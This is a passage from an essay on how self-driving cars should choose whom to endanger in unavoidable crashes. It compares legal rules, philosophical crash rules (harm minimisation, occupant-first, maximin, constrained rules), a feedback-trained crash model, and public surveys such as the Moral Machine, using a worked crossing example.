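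A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. The order can be incomplete. Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can either squeeze past it or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. A rulebook that does not rank obstacle clearance against lane-keeping leaves both options open. Engineers can later rank one rule above the other, which determines which option the car takes.

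If the rules form a single ranked list, the car compares its options on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. A better score on a lower rule cannot make up for a worse score on a higher one, as it could in a weighted sum. But Censi and colleagues also let engineers merge rules of equal rank into one weighted sum, which reintroduces a cost function at that rank.

In one of their examples, the car can hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks "do not cause a collision" above "avoid collisions that others cause", so the car stays in its lane. If we apply the rulebook to the crossing case and count any harm to the cyclist or the occupant as the car's fault, braking scores 0 on the top rule, swerving right 0.18 and swerving left 0.25, so the car brakes.

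If a single rule that counts all expected deaths replaces those two rules, the car swerves left, towards the cyclist, because that option has the lowest total, 0.26. Both rulebooks are equally precise. The method makes explicit which priorities somebody has chosen, but it can't determine what those priorities should be. Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulations would set them after public discussion.

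### What official rules say about choosing between people

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules, including guidance for crashes that a car cannot avoid. Protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between people by features such as age, sex or physical condition, and may not offset victims against one another. The commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

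Parts of this guidance conflict. A car that swerves to reduce the expected number of injuries will sometimes hit a person it would otherwise have missed. It is also unclear who counts as uninvolved, since the cyclist in the crossing case is taking part in traffic but has no part in the emergency.

The German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, makes some of the guidance binding. Section 1e requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section has no rule about numbers of people or about uninvolved people. In the crossing case, a car that brakes uses no personal characteristic, and nor does a car that swerves left on the grounds that 0.26 is less than 0.30, so the provision does not decide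 between them. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an article on the German law, argues that legislation should regulate such dilemmas.

Other official texts mostly set a general safety standard. In 2020, a European Commission expert group recommended that self-driving cars should at least cause no more physical harm to their users or to other road users than conventional driving does (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics of automated vehicles*). Because the recommendation covers each group separately, a manufacturer could not justify making its passengers safer at the expense of cyclists by pointing to a reduction in total harm.

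Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles that the government must prepare, and does not itself rank one person's safety against another's. UN Regulation No. 157 forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It also requires them to avoid any collision they can safely avoid without causing another, much like the fifth rule of RSS. Neither text provides a way to choose between two people when the car cannot avoid hitting one of them.

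### The doctrine of necessity

Santoni de Sio examines whether court rulings on people who harmed one person to save another could guide programmers. He first distinguishes an excuse from a justification. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint has an excuse, because the pressure removes her blame for a wrongful act. Someone who kills in legitimate self-defence has a justification, which makes the act lawful. A programmer working months before a crash cannot plead panic, so the necessity defence can help a manufacturer only as a justification.

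English courts have rarely accepted necessity as a justification for killing. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a companion to eat him, although he was probably about to die anyway. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would certainly kill the weaker one. She would otherwise have died within months, her condition was endangering her sister, and judges had examined the facts before the operation. To find a road accident with similar features, Santoni de Sio has to imagine a pile-up on a high bridge in which everyone will die unless one car pushes another over the edge.

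He gives several reasons why lawyers resist simply counting lives. There may be no common measure for the value of different lives, or people may lack the information to apply one in an emergency. Each person may also have a right to life that nobody may trade against the rights of others. Better sensors and faster computers would help only with the lack of information.

Courts are more permissive about property. In a 1974 American case, the court found in favour of a lorry driver who had damaged somebody's property to avoid colliding with an oncoming vehicle. Santoni de Sio concludes that a programmer may, and perhaps must, have a car damage property to protect people. D'Amato and colleagues, however, count every collision as a harm regardless of severity, and at one point tell the planner to keep new objects as well as people out of the envelope. Suppose swerving right in the crossing case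 would only scrape an empty van and endanger nobody. Read literally, their principles would still require the car to brake, which would probably injure the pedestrian, or worse, so the principles should include an exception for property.

A harder disagreement arises when the van is dangerous to hit. Santoni de Sio, like D'Amato and colleagues, would not let a car systematically hit people who would be safe if not for the car's decision. This rule protects the cyclist. But he also concludes that a car may not target pedestrians or cyclists, even careless ones, if it could hit another vehicle instead. He reasons that courts place a heavier duty on drivers because cars are "potentially dangerous weapons". If braking in lane counts as targeting the pedestrian, the car should swerve right and expose its occupant to a 0.18 risk of death.

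Santoni de Sio thinks the duty to avoid pedestrians and cyclists is probably strict enough to apply even when the occupant will die. But he says manufacturers should not be allowed to program cars to sacrifice their passengers, because manufacturers also owe a duty to their customers. He wants designers and legislators to make such conflicts very unlikely. That is good advice for planning roads, but it does not settle what the car in the crossing case should do. Both analyses start from existing law, but they support different manoeuvres for different reasons.

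### Rules that careful drivers break

Conflicts between law and careful driving also arise on ordinary journeys. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales asked whether self-driving cars should ever mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a law-review article, reports that British police generally tolerate speeds of up to 10 per cent plus 2 mph over the limit, or 35 in a 30 mph zone. Reed and colleagues point out that human drivers escape punishment for most small breaches because nobody sees them, while a self-driving car records its speed continuously. Police and prosecutors would have to decide openly what to do about breaches they now overlook.

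Reed and colleagues found that the organisations and individuals who answered the Law Commission's consultation disagreed about when self-driving cars should be allowed to break traffic rules. Some would never allow speeding and feared that any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. Most would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third to keep traffic flowing. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers don't measure public opinion, but they show that experienced people read the same rules differently.

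British law already allows driving on a footpath to save a life or deal with a similar emergency. The car still has to recognise the emergency, and Reed and colleagues doubt that developers could list every case in advance or teach a car to recognise them from examples. They want legislators to enact an "ethical goal function", a formula for how much society values safety and other goals, so that a car can compare the results of obeying a rule with those of breaking it. This would give the trade-offs democratic authority, but Reed and colleagues do not write the function, and legislators would face the same disagreements as the Law Commission's respondents.

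D'Amato and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should obey every explicit rule unless a collision is imminent. If developers think a rule reduces mobility without improving safety, they should ask regulators to change it. One advantage is that a change in the law would immediately change how every self-driving car drives, which doesn't happen with human drivers. The public could also see which rules the cars follow, and companies would no longer decide for themselves which ones to ignore.

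Strictly obeying the law can be dangerous, though. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought that where and when they stopped at junctions probably contributed. The automated vehicles were early ones, and the comparison does not prove that obeying the law caused the crashes. But other drivers do rely on habits that the traffic code does not describe.

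As a compromise, German law requires an autonomous car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule to bring itself to a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The supervisor then has to judge when a breach is acceptable. For instance, a car may be stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is forbidden. No collision is imminent, so the necessity defence does not apply. Whoever decides whether the car may pass has to weigh the purpose of the rule against the delay to the passengers and the cyclist's comfort and safety.

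## Rules built from crash dilemmas

Traffic law requires careful driving, but it mostly doesn't specify whom a self-driving car should endanger when every option is dangerous. Several philosophers and engineers have proposed rules for making this choice in advance. Each rule selects a manoeuvre by comparing some of the planner's estimates for the available options. In the crossing case, the rules send the car in three different directions.

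### Minimising expected deaths

The simplest rule uses only the probability that each person dies under each manoeuvre. The planner adds up these probabilities for each manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest total. In the crossing case, swerving left has the lowest total, 0.26, so the car swerves towards the cyclist.

A planner that counts only deaths would accept ten permanent spinal injuries to avoid a tiny extra risk of death. Most designers would want to count injuries too, but then someone has to decide how many injuries of each kind are as bad as one death.

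Gogoll and Müller, who want one mandatory setting for all cars, derive harm minimisation from self-interest. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, compare their argument with one by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing how to distribute goods in a community of $N$ people, with an equal chance of ending up in each person's place. If $U_i$ is the well-being of the person in place $i$, the chooser's expected well-being is

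$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\, U_i$$

This is also the community's average well-being, so a selfish person who does not know her place in it makes the same choice as a utilitarian. The same reasoning works for risks. Someone with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the cyclist or the occupant in the crossing case would want the car to swerve left, because her risk of death is then about 0.087, compared with about 0.093 if it swerves right and 0.100 if it brakes.

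Hübner and White think this argument would also justify the "survival lottery" that the philosopher John Harris imagined in 1975. Whenever doctors could save two or more patients with transplants but have no organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and the doctors kill that person and distribute the organs. Fewer people would die overall, and each person would be more likely to receive an organ than to lose their own. Self-interested people who did not know whether they would be donors or recipients should therefore support the lottery, but most people find it unacceptable.

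Gogoll and Müller leave some room for a constraint by noting in a footnote that someone still has to clarify who counts among the "people affected" by a crash, and whether pedestrians do. But Hübner and White point out that Gogoll and Müller's method gives no reason to exclude anyone, because a self-interested chooser might turn out to be a bystander.

### Protecting the occupants first

A car with an occupant-first rule compares the risks to the people inside before it takes account of anyone outside. In the crossing case, the car brakes, as it would on the egoistic setting of the ethical knob.

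The rule produces a moderate result here only because braking happens to be safest for the occupant. Suppose hard braking carried a 0.001 risk that a following lorry would kill the occupant, and swerving left carried no such risk. A strict occupant-first rule would then turn the car towards the cyclist, giving her a 0.24 risk of death to spare the occupant a 0.001 risk. Few people would accept that, so a usable version needs a limit on how much danger the car may impose on others for a small gain to its occupants. It also needs a second rule for cases where two manoeuvres are equally safe for the occupants.

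Christoph von Hugo gave a reason for prioritising occupants before he retracted his statement about Mercedes. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, quotes him as saying that if all you know for sure is that one death can be prevented, preventing it comes first. This is an argument for acting on the most certain information, and a car often has more information about its occupants than about people outside. But it does not favour occupants as such. If the planner could predict with certainty that braking would save the pedestrian, but not what would happen to the occupant, the same argument would favour the pedestrian.

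A better reason is that a manufacturer has special obligations to its customers, as a doctor has to patients. Those obligations also have limits. In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance programmed to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hit pedestrians on the way, and asked whether such programming could ever be justified.

### Minimising harm under a constraint

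Hübner and White keep harm minimisation but add the constraint that the car may not draw uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths. For example, they would not let a car drive into a pavement or a roadside café to save its occupants or people in other cars. Among the manoeuvres that remain, the car picks the one that does the least harm.

They offer two ways to define "uninvolved". One restates Foot's negative and positive duties as negative rights not to be harmed and positive rights to be helped. Foot thought a doctor may refuse one patient a huge dose of a scarce drug if the same amount would save five others, because the choice is only between helping one and helping five. She thought the doctor may not kill a patient for his organs, because that injures one person to help others. On this definition, uninvolved people are those who would be unaffected if the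 car took no action, and their right not to be killed outranks other people's right to be saved.

On the other definition, which comes from a 1976 article by Thomson, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the dangers of traffic. In one of her examples, five workmen on the main track know about the danger and are paid more because of it. The mayor has invited a picnicker to have lunch on the side track, with an assurance that it is safe. Thomson thinks that if the mayor has to decide where the trolley goes, he should let the five die, because the picnicker has a stronger claim against him.

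In the crossing case, the cyclist is safe unless the car turns towards her, so the constraint rules out swerving left. Of the two remaining manoeuvres, swerving right has the lower total (0.28 against 0.30), so the car swerves right and hits the van.

However, neither definition gives this result on its own. If braking counts as taking no action, the occupant is also safe unless the car turns, so the rights definition rules out the van too and the car brakes. On the claims definition, the cyclist counts as involved because she voluntarily entered traffic, so no option is ruled out and the car swerves towards her. To choose the van, a designer has to protect the cyclist because she was safe, but deny the occupant the same protection because the occupant chose to travel in the car. This combination is defensible, but it is a further moral choice. Hübner and White deliberately do not choose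 between the definitions or turn them into a concrete rule.

Hübner and White acknowledge another difficulty with the rights definition. Foot's tram driver has only negative duties, so he should minimise harm, and a planner that selects a trajectory several times a second seems much like that driver. They reply that the algorithm's designer is more like Thomson's bystander, who would be letting people die, not killing them, if the trolley ran on. Unlike the designer, however, the bystander had no part in building the trolley or sending it down the track.

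Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a simpler rule, that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He argues that this holds even if we should divert the trolley in the standard case. If the occupant counts as one of those others, the car in the crossing case should brake.

### Leben's maximin rule

The American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He called this situation the original position. He thought people in it would follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

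The philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into a crash rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre, then uses maximin to find the manoeuvre that a self-interested person would agree to from the original position. In the crossing case, the person worst off is the pedestrian if the car brakes (0.70 chance of survival), the cyclist if it swerves left (0.76), and the occupant if it swerves right (0.82). Swerving right gives the worst-off person the highest chance of survival, so the car swerves right and hits the van.

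| Rule | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | Left, towards the cyclist |
| Lowest risk to the occupant | 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | Brake |
| Fewest expected deaths, cyclist protected | 0.30 | excluded | 0.28 | Right, into the van |
| Highest minimum chance of survival | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Right, into the van |

The constrained rule and maximin both select the van, but for unrelated reasons. If hitting the van gave the occupant a 0.25 risk of death instead of 0.18, the total would be 0.35, and the constrained rule would have the car brake. Maximin would send the car towards the cyclist, because her 0.76 chance of survival would be higher than the occupant's 0.75.

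Harsanyi and Leben both ask what rule people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy. They reach different rules because they disagree about how such people would handle risk. Harsanyi thinks they would maximise the average outcome, while Leben thinks they would make the worst outcome as good as possible. Assuming that people do not know their position is therefore not enough to determine which crash rule is fair.

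Maximin also ignores how many people are in danger. Suppose one manoeuvre leaves one person with a 0.70 chance of survival and endangers nobody else, while another leaves ten people with a 0.71 chance each. Maximin selects the second, although it raises the expected number of deaths from 0.3 to 2.9. The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues against Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

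### Learning a rule from human feedback

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben regards moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested beings. He thinks engineers should work on that problem directly rather than simulate the psychology that evolved to solve it. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *The Ethical Decision Head*. They train a crash rule on people's judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare pairs of outputs and a system learns to produce the kind they prefer.

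Their software is meant to take over from the ordinary planner when braking cannot prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers describing the scene, including the car's speed, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each direction. It chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The designers removed braking as an option, although braking can make a crash less deadly even when it cannot prevent one.

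Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, with a codebook that gives the correct answer under two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, is always to maintain course. Separately, two people with no training in ethics looked at pairs of actions and marked the more ethical one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each action a score $R$ that predicts these choices. It treats the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

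$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. The driving software then learned to maximise a reward that weighted this score at 0.7 and a hand-written safety term at 0.3.

The Kantian version learned to maintain course every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training works, since a program that ignored the scene would also be right every time. The utilitarian version matched the codebook in only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios, or 17 of 40. It never swerved left, although this was the correct answer in half of all 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have been right more often over the full set. When Mbrice and colleagues trained the software on the hand-written reward alone, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

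Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the software learned human ethics as people practise it. The evidence for this is weak. They acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general and are very few for training a reward model. A dislike of redirecting harm also doesn't explain why the software still swerved right but never left. In their analysis of the training, they describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences, which is a technical failure rather than a discovery about ethics. The 90.3 per cent is the highest point of a training curve, so it is not strictly comparable with the test score of 42.5.

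The experiment's versions of the two theories are also rough. The utilitarian answers count pedestrians but not passengers, whose deaths matter just as much to a utilitarian. An optional Kantian penalty, switched off by default, punishes swerving into a pedestrian on the grounds that this uses her as a means. But a car that swerves into someone to avoid a larger group does not use her for anything, since the group would be just as safe if she were not there. Still, the experiment shows that a rule learned from feedback can differ greatly from the one its designers had in mind, and that they may need a written standard to notice the difference.

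### How real crashes differ from trolley cases

All these rules come from dilemmas with a short list of options and a known number for each person. In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that such dilemmas differ from real crashes in ways that matter ethically. In a trolley case, one person makes one decision on the spot. As Hübner and White summarise the argument, many people design a crash algorithm, and they plan for a range of future situations and can take far more into account. They can therefore consider how a rule will affect other road users' behaviour over the years. For example, if people learned that cars turn towards cyclists to reduce expected deaths, some would stop cycling.

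Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm says that students often ask whether someone who redirects a trolley would go to prison, and that their teachers tell them to set the question aside. Nobody could set it aside after a real crash. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied all responsibility when a driver died that year with the company's Autopilot on. After an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Uber offered her family a settlement, which Nyholm regards as an attempt to evade legal accountability.

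Responsibility for the danger matters as well. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that someone who recklessly causes an emergency may fairly bear more of the risk than people who took proper care. Kamm similarly argues that people in car crashes, unlike those on the trolley tracks, often aren't equally innocent. None of the four rules in the table uses the fact that the pedestrian ignored the signal. Hübner and White's claims definition could use it, since they list carelessness as something that may weaken a person's claim.

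Nyholm and Smids also stressed that a trolley case specifies who will die, while designers of a crash algorithm have to work with probabilities and harms of unknown size. They argued that reasoning about risks is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". The crossing case partly meets this objection by including probabilities, but it treats them as exact.

Hübner and White think that constraints handle uncertainty better than harm minimisation does, and they are partly right. If a constraint rules out hitting the cyclist, an error in the estimate of her risk cannot change what the car does. But the totals for braking and hitting the van differ by only 0.02, so a small error in either can still change the choice between them. A constraint also needs a risk threshold, because almost any hard braking slightly endangers somebody behind, and a car that could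 never expose an uninvolved person to any risk could not drive.

### What idealised cases can still show

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends trolley cases against the objection that they are unrealistic. He compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still helps predict how real gases behave. Similarly, trolley cases can show which features make an act right or wrong, even if no car ever meets one.

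Keeling's main example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let him hit the crowd, killing several people. Or it can accelerate into him, which would kill him but deflect the motorcycle and save the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would be obliged to kill him. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible. If he is right, something else matters too, probably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The scene is unlikely, but the argument still holds if real manoeuvres also differ in whether they do harm or allow it.

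Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car considers several ways the world might be, $\omega_1$ to $\omega_n$, such as one in which the pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she does not. It has a degree of belief in each, $cr(\omega_i)$, and a function $u$ that gives the moral value of the outcome $x_i$ that an action would have there. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

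$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\, u(x_i)$$

In Keeling's view, trolley cases help to decide what belongs in the value function $u$, such as whether killing is worse than letting die. This must be decided before expected value can be calculated. Probabilities enter that calculation separately, through $cr$.

This is a good reply to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant, but it doesn't establish how much weight designers should give each consideration. The crossing case shows why they need to know. Suppose a death counts $k$ times as much if the victim would have been safe had the car braked, as is true of the cyclist and the occupant. The weighted harm from braking is still 0.30, while that from swerving left is $0.01 + 0.25k$ and that from swerving right is $0.10 + 0.18k$. If $k$ is 1, the car swerves left, as before, but once $k$ exceeds 1.16, it brakes. The cases of the motorcyclist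 and Foot's surgeon both support a $k$ above 1, but neither shows whether it should be 1.1 or 10.

Keeling accepts that trolley cases cannot provide the whole answer, but he argues that the considerations they include are still relevant even if they leave out responsibility or special obligations. Nyholm, who with Smids had called the trolley literature a poor guide to crash algorithms, now takes a similar position. He recommends comparing trolley cases with real crashes as one method among several, partly because listing the differences helps show what matters in the crashes.

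Patrick Lin worries that discussions of the trolley problem only reproduce old disagreements. Hübner and White respond that a rule can combine theories by protecting uninvolved people, as believers in rights want, and minimising harm among everyone else, as utilitarians want. They add that other drivers will find a car with fixed constraints easier to predict than one that recalculates costs and benefits in each situation. This compromise might well attract wider support than a rule based on a single theory, but people would still have to agree on who is uninvolved.

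### Ordinary traffic instead of emergencies

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that self-driving cars will face real dilemmas. As Keeling reports it, his argument is that a car driving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car going too fast to avoid it will probably lack the control to choose whom to hit. Rebecca Davnall reaches a related conclusion from vehicle dynamics. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, she argues that the best response to every such scenario is for the car to make the best emergency stop it can.

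If Davnall is right, the numbers in the crossing case are unrealistic, because braking would nearly always give both the lowest total and the lowest risk to the cyclist. Much of the disagreement between the rules would then matter little in practice. Whether Davnall is right is an empirical question for crash tests. Keeling mentions a possible counterexample in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge.

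Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction from the hard questions that ordinary driving raises. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez quote his examples: approaching a crossing with limited visibility, turning left across oncoming traffic, and driving through a busy junction. In each, the car has to balance safety against mobility and other values.

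The best reason to take such situations seriously is how often they occur. Suppose a fleet approaches crossings with a blocked view 100 million times a year, at a speed that adds a 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone each time. That speed would cause an average of ten deaths a year. In the crossing case, braking and swerving left differ by 0.04 expected deaths, so the fleet would have to face 250 such emergencies a year for the choice of crash rule to matter as much.

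Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users even in regular traffic, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the resulting ethical questions. For example, a car that moves left to leave room for a cyclist comes closer to oncoming traffic, even though there is no emergency to brake for.

Himmelreich also thinks that using trolley cases means looking for a moral answer where people need a political one. In his view, moral philosophy is about how individuals should act, while political philosophy is about how people who disagree should arrange their society. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues go further and separate the two completely. They discuss Himmelreich's example of a passenger who is late for a meeting and would pay to override some of the car's safety features. They treat whether she should pay as a moral question, because it involves her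 own interests and other people's, and whether anyone should be allowed to pay as a political question about what a community wants and how to achieve it.

This usefully corrects the idea that a philosopher or a manufacturer could solve the problem alone. But legislators voting on a crash rule still need reasons to prefer one rule to another. If they were considering harm minimisation, for instance, they would want to know that it requires a car to kill the motorcyclist in Keeling's case.

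### Sorting people by type

A more direct objection is that crash rules discriminate. In some scenarios in surveys such as the Moral Machine, people choose between the old and the young. Germany forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age. The rules in the table do not use age or sex, but a rule can still treat people differently because of a trait it never mentions.

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that bias typically appears when a characteristic irrelevant to the matter at hand influences a judgement and makes it unfair. On this definition, discrimination depends on which characteristics are relevant. A pedestrian's profession is irrelevant to her claim to safety, but her lack of protection is relevant because it affects how badly a collision would hurt her.

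Physical vulnerability is difficult to use in a crash rule because it overlaps with age and with how careful people are. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and the one with a helmet has a 0.10 risk of death while the one without has a 0.20 risk. A rule that minimises expected deaths steers the car towards the cyclist who took precautions. An older person is also usually more likely to die in a collision at a given speed than a healthy young adult. If the planner estimates each person's risk individually, the same rule steers the car towards the younger person, even if the code doesn't use age as an input. A designer can prevent this by using one risk estimate for all pedestrians at a given speed and another for all cyclists, but the car will then sometimes choose the manoeuvre that kills more people.

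Occupant-first rules sort people in another way, by whether they are inside the car. When every car follows such a rule, people who cannot afford to travel by car, or who prefer to walk, bear more of the danger on every street. This makes the rule harder to defend than a parent's concern for a child in the back seat, though the two may seem similar.

John Harris, who invented the survival lottery, later raised a related objection to crash rules. Nyholm reports his view that cars should not "target" some people over others, because this allows machines to punish people and condemn them to death. Harris wants society to settle such matters through slow legal and moral deliberation. His objection is strongest against rules that rank people by their worth, and weaker against a rule that protects the cyclist because she was safe until the car turned, since that rule would protect anyone else in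 her place.

Rules about conduct are harder to assess. Kauppinen and Kamm would count the pedestrian's disregard of the signal against her, and they could say that this only distributes a danger somebody has to bear and doesn't punish her. But the car can detect only that she crossed on red. She may be a reckless adult, a child, or a visitor who misread the lights, and a rule that gives less protection to anyone who crosses on red treats them all as reckless.

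## What surveys of the public can and cannot show

Philosophers have not agreed on a crash rule, and traffic law mostly does not provide one, so several research groups have asked the public how self-driving cars should behave. Their results can help predict whether people will buy such cars and accept them on the road. Some writers also want to use the results to choose the rules, but that needs further argument, because a popular rule can still be wrong.

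### Approving of a car but not buying it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys of 182 to 451 people. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The journal *Science* published the work in 2016.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. These results are the basis for the common claim that people approve of utilitarian cars.

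However, approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. When the car could save only one pedestrian by sacrificing its passenger, just 23 per cent approved. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms and gave few to one that swerved into one pedestrian to save another. The crossing case is much closer to these choices than to a choice between one life and ten, so the survey results give little support for swerving towards the cyclist to lower expected deaths slightly.

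Participants were also reluctant to buy the car they approved of. When they imagined riding with a family member, they still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral. But on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. They also did not want the law to require such sacrifices. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

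Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to use the utilitarian car. Gogoll and Müller make a similar observation in arguing for a mandatory setting, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that one could backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that cars which put their passengers first would kill 100, and that utilitarian cars would kill 95. If a utilitarian law delayed the switch to self-driving cars by one year, 900 more people would die that year. Since utilitarian cars would save only five more lives a year, it would take 180 years to make up for those deaths.

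This argument depends on the prediction that buyers would stay away. Participants didn't spend any money or compare prices, and few of them can have ridden in a self-driving car in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and may not last. Passengers in driverless taxis also don't buy the car, and they may never ask what rule it follows.

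### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers had the idea for the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and asked which group the car should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed 40 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made in ten languages.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. The characters differed in age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were pets. The scenarios also varied the number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Comparing many combinations let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the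 old.

Awad and colleagues also sorted countries into three clusters with similar answers. Respondents in the western cluster, which covers North America and much of Europe, more strongly preferred to let the car stay on course. Those in the eastern cluster, which includes many East Asian and Islamic countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing people who obey the law. Those in the southern cluster, which covers Latin America and countries with French influence, had stronger preferences for sparing women, the young and people of high status. The differences correlate with national institutions. For example, respondents in poorer countries were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because their authorities enforce traffic rules less strictly.

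A sample this large gives very precise estimates of what the site's visitors preferred, but its size doesn't make those visitors representative of the public, since they all had internet access and chose to take part. A correlation between institutions and preferences across countries doesn't establish that the institutions cause the preferences.

Putting the same questions to a representative sample would still not produce a crash rule. In the crossing case, people's preference for sparing the law-abiding counts against the pedestrian, but their preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers counts in her favour. To combine the two, an engineer would need to know how much extra risk people think the car may impose on someone who ignored the signal. That can't be worked out from Moral Machine answers, because every death in its scenarios is certain.

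### What a forced choice hides

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups to spare, and could not answer that the difference between the groups should not matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this format produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. In several studies, they let people choose equal treatment and found more support for equality than the original results suggest.

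A survey that forces people to choose whom to save can show a preference that most of them reject. Suppose 80 out of 100 respondents think age should be irrelevant and choose at random, while the other 20 always save the younger person. About 60 will choose the young and 40 the old. A researcher who sees only these totals will report a preference for the young, although four out of five respondents reject the use of age.

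Forcing a choice is reasonable when a survey asks about the manoeuvre, because the car has to do something, and a survey that lets people avoid the question may only measure their discomfort with it. Treating people equally, however, is a constraint on how the car chooses. A car that ignores age and sex could still stay in its lane, minimise expected deaths or pick at random. Bigman and Gray's finding therefore helps a designer decide what to leave out of a rule, and it agrees with the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. It doesn't help with the crossing case, where none of the rules uses such characteristics.

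The same problem affects rules trained on human feedback. If raters think two actions are equally good or bad but must mark one as better, the software learns a preference the raters do not have.

### Judging everyday driving

Most journeys involve no choice about whom to kill, so some researchers ask people about ordinary driving instead. According to the agent-deed-consequence model, people judge an action by combining the character and intentions of the person who acts (the agent), whether the act follows the rules (the deed), and how it turns out (the consequence). *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of the model on traffic.

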